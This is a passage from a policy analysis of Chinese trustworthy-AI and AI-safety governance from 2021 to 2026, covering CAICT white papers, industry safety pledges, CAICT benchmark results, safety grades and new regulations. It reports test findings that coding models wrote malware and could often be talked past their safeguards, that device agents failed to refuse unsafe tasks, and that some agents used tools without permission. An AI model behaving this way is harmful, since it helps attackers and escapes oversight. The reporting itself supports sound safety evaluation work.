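A month after the white paper's release, the policy analyst Matt Sheehan reviewed it in *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (MacroPolo, 2021). He found that the five characteristics matched a framework from the consulting firm Deloitte almost exactly and were close to the OECD's definition of trustworthy AI. He took this as a sign that Chinese policy experts were following debates abroad, which seems right, since a section of the white paper reviews dozens of foreign and international initiatives. But because the list is so similar to a consulting firm's, it is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would require of companies.

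Sheehan also argued that testing would be central to trustworthy AI in China. CAICT had launched its first official "Trustworthy AI Evaluation" in April 2021, three months before the white paper, and called on Chinese companies to submit their products. Sheehan expected the early tests to be crude, because nobody had settled how to measure qualities such as explainability. He thought they would probably improve and could become a cornerstone of AI governance in China and internationally.

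Sheehan was right that CAICT would go on testing. The three subjects of CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)* were innovation, practical engineering, and trustworthiness and safety. In September 2022 CAICT's chief engineer, Wei Ran, announced an evaluation system that covered product capability, application maturity and risk control. Only risk control is clearly about safety. Much of the programme measured how useful products were, whereas Sheehan had hoped for benchmarks of explainability and robustness.

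The white paper had some lasting influence at CAICT. In March 2023 Wang was still presenting its five characteristics and called Tao's four requirements the "four rulers" for judging trustworthiness. Wang also acknowledged that principles achieve little by themselves, complaining in the slides that "it's hard to get programmers to solve ethical problems" and mentioning scholars who regard companies' ethical principles as "moral whitewashing". Wang's detailed advice was about recommendation algorithms that keep showing people similar content, and about deepfakes, for which Wang wanted both visible labels and hidden watermarks.

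### The 2022 forum and the joint laboratory

CAICT and the academy co-hosted a forum on trustworthy AI at WAIC on 1 September 2022. More than 20 experts, officials and company representatives took part. Tao and CAICT officials unveiled a "Trustworthy AI Joint Laboratory", which the academy had set up with CAICT's East China branch. CAICT, the academy and several other institutions and companies also released a report on the trustworthy AI industry that included a map of the industry's companies and recommendations. *How the World AI Conference Shaped the Future of Trustworthy AI*, an article by phone maker OPPO's security lab, Amber Lab, gives the fullest account of the forum, although the version online is a condensed repost.

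There seems to be no first-hand account of the laboratory from either CAICT or JD, so it is hard to tell whether it ever had staff, had a budget or produced anything. Joint laboratories at Chinese companies range from real research groups to ones that exist mostly in name. JD also promoted industrial AI at the same conference. *JD Cloud Aims to Accelerate Industrial AI* (Liu, 2022), a post on JD's corporate blog, describes a speech in which Cao Peng, the chair of JD's technology committee, called for AI throughout industrial supply chains.

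That month CAICT and the academy published a second white paper, *人工智能生成内容（AIGC）白皮书* (2022), on AI-generated content. Judging by the credits on its diagrams, the academy probably wrote most of the technical chapter and CAICT the chapter on applications. The paper cites the academy's own Vega and ViTAE models as examples of progress, and discusses at length virtual shop assistants and 3D product models, both useful to JD.

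The section on risks is surprisingly specific for a paper published two months before ChatGPT. CAICT and the academy warned that generated content was becoming realistic enough to fool the public, and that almost anyone could now swap faces or voices. They wrote that companies with limited resources tend to put their own interests first and underinvest in safety. They also noted that copyright law was unsettled, since a Beijing court had denied protection to machine-made content in 2019 and a Shenzhen court had granted it to an article by Tencent's writing software in 2020.

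The paper's main proposal was labelling. It recommended that the government explore rules requiring people who make synthetic content to disclose it, and that companies start labelling such content voluntarily. It also called for industry standards, evaluation and blacklists, and transparency reports from platforms. The paper deserves little credit for the idea of regulating synthetic media, because it cites government rules on "deep synthesis" that were already in draft.

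CAICT and the academy now described generative models that combine text and images as, in some respects, an important step towards AGI. They did not repeat their earlier advice to be cautious about AGI, and they left it out of their discussion of risks. One paper on a different subject is too little to show that the academy had changed its mind. Still, the academy passed up its second chance in just over a year to write with a government body about the risks of very capable AI.

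CAICT got most of the public credit for both papers. China Daily attributed the 2021 paper to CAICT alone. CSIS, a Washington think tank, also credited only CAICT when it translated part of the 2022 paper, the *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) White Paper*.

JD's website also has a page named after an "AI responsibility manifesto" from the academy, but the page now shows other text, which does not include the manifesto's commitments or signatories.

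### Ant, SenseTime and standards

The academy and CAICT are known to have produced only two white papers and an industry report together. CAICT ran the testing programme itself and had started it before the first white paper came out. Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment service Alipay, did more work on testing than JD.

At the forum that JD co-hosted, Ant launched a testing platform with Tsinghua University and CAICT's cloud computing and big data institute, and opened it to other companies. AntTech's *Highlights from the 2022 World AI Conference* calls it "AntJian" and describes it as an AI safety product, while OPPO Amber Lab's account calls it a "security detection platform". "Security" may be the better translation. In 2021 Ant had been training AI to imitate hackers to find weaknesses in its own fraud controls, and the platform may well have grown out of that work.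 It had reached version 2.0 by the time SenseTime and CAICT wrote about it in 2023.

Ant also took over JD's role as CAICT's co-author. At WAIC on 7 July 2023, CAICT, Tsinghua and Ant released a white paper on progress in trustworthy AI, according to BestHub, a site that summarises Chinese technology articles. The director of CAICT's East China branch, which had set up the joint laboratory with JD ten months earlier, took part in the release. CAICT may have preferred a partner with a testing product.

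SenseTime, best known for face recognition, announced its own white paper on AI governance at WAIC, in which it argued that companies should back up their promises with technical verification (SenseTime, 2022). In 2023 it wrote a report with CAICT on the trustworthiness of large models. The copy that SenseTime (2024) posted has diagrams of SenseTime's own "SenseTrust" tools, Ant's platform, Alibaba's governance of generative AI, and Baidu's systems for securing large models and checking their output. JD doesn't seem to be among the examples, although it presented ChatRhino in 2023. The report set no standard and involved no testing, but some of the companies in it had built tools for testing or securing their models.

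SenseTime also helped lead a standards working group on AI trustworthiness, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. SESEC says a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the group, with deputy leaders from SenseTime, Intellifusion (computer vision) and Hisense (electronics). It credits the group with two industry-association standards that predate JD Explore Academy: a 2018 specification for assessing deep-learning algorithms and a 2019 standard for testing the quality of machine-learning models.

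Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and JD held none of these leading posts. They may have helped to draft individual standards, because Chinese committees usually draw on many companies. The *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) from CESI, another think tank under CAICT's ministry, lists all the AI standards that China had or was planning at the time. A company's name on a standard would be weak evidence of safety work, since a drafter may have contributed a whole testing method or only attended a few meetings.

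## Safety commitments and testing, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Ant, signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) of the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), which CAICT leads. JD.com, which had helped CAICT write the 2021 white paper, was not among the signatories.

### The six commitments

Each company promised to:

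1. put someone in charge of AI safety, set up a specialist team, and manage risks for as long as it develops and runs a system
2. test models before releasing or updating them, including by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave
3. protect training data from tampering and keep users' data private
4. secure the hardware and software its AI runs on, and simulate attacks to find weaknesses
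5. tell the public about its safety measures and about its models' abilities, limits and risks
6. do research on frontier safety, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots

Only the sixth commitment is clearly about frontier AI safety, and even that one lists bias first. The third and fourth mostly concern ordinary information security. The second could cover dangerous capabilities, but the fields it lists for testing are industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The commitments have no deadlines or penalties, and each company sets its own "realistic safety risk baselines".

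Readers may also take "red-teaming" to mean more than it does. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that Chinese standards on generative AI use the same term for questioning a model to check that its answers are "safe", including politically safe. A signatory could probably meet much of the second commitment with tests for political content that it already has to run.

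AIIA's history is the best argument for taking the pledge seriously. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that in 2019 and 2020, AIIA groups led by CAICT officials wrote recommendations and an industry pledge that became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that signed in 2024 may have been getting used to future regulation.

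### Why JD might be missing

AIIA called the 17 companies the first to sign, so others could have joined later. There seems to be no public record of JD doing so, but it may have signed by now, since a late signature could easily go unreported.

One possible reason for JD's absence is that AIIA wanted the developers of leading language models. The list partly supports this. It includes DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and ByteDance's cloud company, Volcano Engine, and JD's ChatRhino was never comparable to their models. But it also includes Megvii, which is best known for face recognition, the antivirus company 360 and two state telecom operators. Moonshot is missing, although Singer counts it among the Chinese developers whose models competed with OpenAI's at the time.

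JD had also lost the people who worked with CAICT. Bowen Zhou left in 2021, and Dacheng Tao may have left by the time of the pledge. The timing fits this explanation, but there is no evidence that either man would have made a difference had he stayed. The signatories were companies, not research labs, so JD's management probably made the decision.

It is also possible that AIIA never asked JD or that JD declined, but there is no evidence for either. CAICT knew JD, having set up a joint laboratory with its academy two years earlier. The missing signature is only weak evidence about JD's safety practices, because a company can test its models without signing anything.

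### The 2025 framework and the argument about DeepSeek

On 26 July 2025 CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, presented at WAIC CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), an expanded version of the pledge. CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing institutions, including CAICT, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. In 2025 it had no budget or dedicated staff of its own, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025).

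The framework has a seventh commitment, to cooperate internationally on safety and to teach the public about AI. CnAISDA also rewrote the sixth, so that companies now promise to assess how people could misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations. CAICT presented this as an addition on frontier risks, which is accurate for misuse. However, CnAISDA removed the sentence about "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, the original's closest reference to loss of control. This was probably careless drafting and not a change of policy, since CnAISDA called in its founding document for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks.

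AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round, and treated compliance as a key indicator of how seriously Chinese developers take safety. Critics of that reading say there was no second round, because the framework was a plan for future work that companies had not yet signed. They add that DeepSeek and other large companies disclosed that same month how they were carrying out the original commitments.

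CnAISDA's announcement fits the critics' account better. It lists no companies. The network's members launch the framework in their own name, and CAICT promises to work on disclosure and testing with "signatory companies", which could simply mean the companies that signed in December. DeepSeek's absence therefore probably means very little. The disclosures are also weak evidence, because the companies are describing their own work. CAICT's promised tests would be better.

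### The Seoul commitments

AIIA's pledge resembles the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Singer finds some of the language identical and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The two pledges differ mainly in what happens when a test goes badly. As MLex (2025) explains, Seoul signatories promise to publish a safety framework, to define which severe risks they would consider intolerable, and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model.

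If a company finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the Seoul commitments call for it to have already said publicly whether that risk is intolerable, and to withhold the model if safeguards can't reduce the risk enough. AIIA's commitments call for the company to test the model and manage the risk, but don't require it to name a result that would stop the release. Singer suggests that the Chinese government saw such limits as too restrictive while it was trying to use AI to boost the economy. AIIA's text does cover data and infrastructure security more fully, and it has a line on open-source models, which the Seoul text lacks.

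Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, although the organisers had approached others. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025. JD is not among the known signatories, but neither are Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI were also among the first 17 companies to sign the AIIA's safety commitments.

AI Frontiers wrote in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and called compliance elsewhere "patchy". Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published a safety framework by mid-2026, two years after promising one.

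### CAICT's tests of Chinese models

CAICT published its most informative safety results in 2025, on models that write computer code. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), CAICT tested 15 open-source models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models, two from DeepSeek and none from JD.

CAICT had the models turn text into code, rewrite code and explain it. It tested for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware. Concordia AI, a Chinese group that does research and consulting on AI safety, summarised the results in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. CAICT rated one model's risk "controllable", three low, nine medium and two high. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. When testers used more advanced tricks to get around the safeguards, the models refused less than 40% of the time,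 and they resisted malicious rewriting tasks 53.7% of the time.

CAICT did not name the models behind most results, so readers can't tell which two were high-risk. But at least five of the nine Qwen models must have been medium or high risk, because 11 of the 15 models were and only six came from companies other than Alibaba. This is some evidence that Alibaba still lacked strong safeguards seven months after signing the commitments, although the test doesn't show whether its safeguards had been weaker before.

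CAICT's other results from 2025 are narrower. It found that another 15 models all hallucinated more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. This was a retreat from frontier safety, since CAICT's benchmark had covered subjects such as a model's "appeal for power" when it began in April 2024. CAICT also kept working with Ant. They tested DeepSeek's R1 model and found sensitive content in 6% of its reasoning. City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) reports that in July 2025 they joined other institutions in plans to make open models safer.

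In a November 2025 report, CAICT said it would rank risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control over AGI "medium-low" priority because it thought this very severe but unlikely soon. The report did not discuss biological or chemical weapons, which surprised Concordia, since Yu Xiaohui had spoken publicly about their importance.

CAICT widened the benchmark again in February 2026. Version 2.0 covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, but according to AI Safety in China, the tests planned for the first half of the year covered only part of this. The first results showed that AI agents on phones and other devices produced little harmful text but often failed to refuse unsafe tasks. Companies that take CAICT's tests receive certificates, but registration is voluntary, so a company that expects to do badly can stay away. CAICT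 also often withholds names, so JD could have taken part in some rounds without outsiders knowing.

Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities were also building a new state-led benchmark in July 2026. The concerns Chen mentions, data leaks and hallucinations, are closer to trustworthy AI than to frontier safety.

### Grades and disclosure

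The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies from America, Europe and China. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, with 0.88 and 0.87 points on a scale where an A is worth 4, and DeepSeek got an F, with 0.47. Anthropic had the best result, a C+ with 2.66. The American company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed.

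The institute, an American nonprofit, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. All three Chinese companies failed in risk assessment and in "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people. They did better on current harms, where Alibaba and Z.ai each got a C- and Meta got a D-. None of the three had published a safety framework. The institute wrote that their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies.

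The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish secrecy from bad practice. An F in risk assessment therefore means the reviewers saw almost no evidence of tests, though the company may have done some. To reduce bias, the institute gave its reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation. It chose companies mainly by how capable their models were, so it did not grade JD.

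The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found published safety results for 31 models, and only nine of those had results published at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun, so JD was again left out.

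The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. Nine companies can't have built 857 flagship models in under six years, so many of the releases must be small or specialised variants, and a weak translation model has little need for bioweapons testing. The share for each company's most capable models would be more useful. Still, seven of the nine companies had promised in December 2024 to be open about their models' risks.

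| Company | AIIA commitments, December 2024 | Seoul commitments, by February 2025 | Models in CAICT's 2025 coding test | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | yes | yes | 4 | D- |
| Alibaba | yes | no | 9 | D- |
| DeepSeek | yes | no | 2 | F |
| MiniMax | yes | yes | 0 | not graded |
| 01.AI | yes | yes | 0 | not graded |
| Baidu | yes | no | 0 | not graded |
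| Tencent | yes | no | 0 | not graded |
| ByteDance | yes, through Volcano Engine | no | 0 | not graded |
| JD.com | no | no | 0 | not graded |

Since receiving its F, DeepSeek has commissioned an outside safety evaluation, which Concordia AI published in November 2026 as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*. Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance, so it didn't depend on the outcome. These are good terms, although an evaluator that wants more such work still has a reason to be lenient. If "0813" stands for 13 August, the assessment came out more than three months after that version of the model, too late to inform a decision about releasing it.

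Concordia also tests models without a commission, for its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating, according to AI Safety in China. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise may reflect a change in method, because Concordia had introduced a new version of the platform in July. The headline findings cover trends without identifying companies, so they provide no information about JD.

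### What JD has signed

On 4 December 2025, JD and seven other platforms signed a six-point agreement on AI in online retail with the Beijing Consumers Association, according to CHEAA, a Chinese household appliance association. The other platforms were Meituan, Pinduoduo, Vipshop, Douyin, Kuaishou, Xiaohongshu and WeChat Channels. The consumers association had investigated for three months and found undisclosed AI-generated presenters, misleading marketing and weak oversight.

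Under the agreement, platforms ban deepfakes that impersonate celebrities, require clear labels on AI-generated material, punish sellers who tamper with the labels, and combine automatic detection with human checks (MLex, *Chinese platforms sign first responsible-AI pledge after probe flags oversight gaps*, 2025). JD Explore Academy and CAICT had recommended voluntary labelling in their 2022 white paper, so on labelling JD agreed to roughly what its own researchers had proposed.

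The promises are more specific than most of AIIA's, and outsiders can check them by looking at JD's app. But they are about consumer protection, and none would matter much for a model that could help with a cyberattack.

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed another AIIA pledge, on the safety of AI agents. AI Safety in China gives the number of companies but not their names, so it is unclear whether JD signed. This pledge would suit JD's current work better than the 2024 one, because the company is building models to operate robots, and a robot that misunderstands an instruction in a warehouse can injure someone.

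There don't seem to be widely known safety test results for JD's JoyAI models, from JD or anyone else, though JD may well test the models privately. It is also unclear whether JD has a team or named person responsible for AI safety, which AIIA's first commitment requires of signatories.

### Ethics committees, standards and company departments

JD has less choice about following the newer rules. On 2 April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a committee has to review a project before it goes ahead. Some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. Companies may pay a service centre to review projects, but the same centre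 can't do both reviews of one project.

An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the ministry removed that exception. JD chose to make ethics one of its academy's founding fields in 2020. The company now presumably has to run a committee whether or not the academy still works on ethics, though it doesn't seem to have announced one. CAICT and CESI are still writing important details, such as how to assess ethical risks and what skills reviewers need. CAICT is also considering its own service centre, which would give it an interest in the standards it helps to write.

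TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, set up a working group on AI safety on 20 March 2026. Its chair is Bowen Zhou, who planned JD Explore Academy and now directs Shanghai AI Lab. Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise each other's safety tests. He had taken a much more relaxed view of advanced AI in 2020. Zhou had left JD more than four years before the group was set up, so his appointment shows little about JD's influence on standards.

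The committee's priorities for 2026 are more practical than Zhou's speech and include the safety of agents, guardrails, personal data and services that imitate people. TC260 also published a 90-page report on agents that lists 11 threats and proposes eight standards. Most of the threats are near-term problems such as data leaks and agents using tools without permission, but some of the recommended measures limit an agent's autonomy or let people intervene.

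Binding rules have already changed what companies sell. A regulation on AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026, bans virtual partners for children and requires parental consent for users under 14. According to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026), Alibaba and then ByteDance took agent features offline before the rules took effect because they had not yet worked out how to comply. No voluntary pledge is known to have had such a visible effect. This fits the view of Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, that China's frontier labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance.

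ByteDance also created a top-level department for "AI data and safety", level with its model team, Seed, and its video app, Douyin. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) names Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive, as its head. The department grew out of a data team from 2023, and the tasks TechNode lists are finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data. Cheng, in *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, translates the name as "data and security". On this evidence, despite its name, it is mainly a training-data department and not a frontier safety team.
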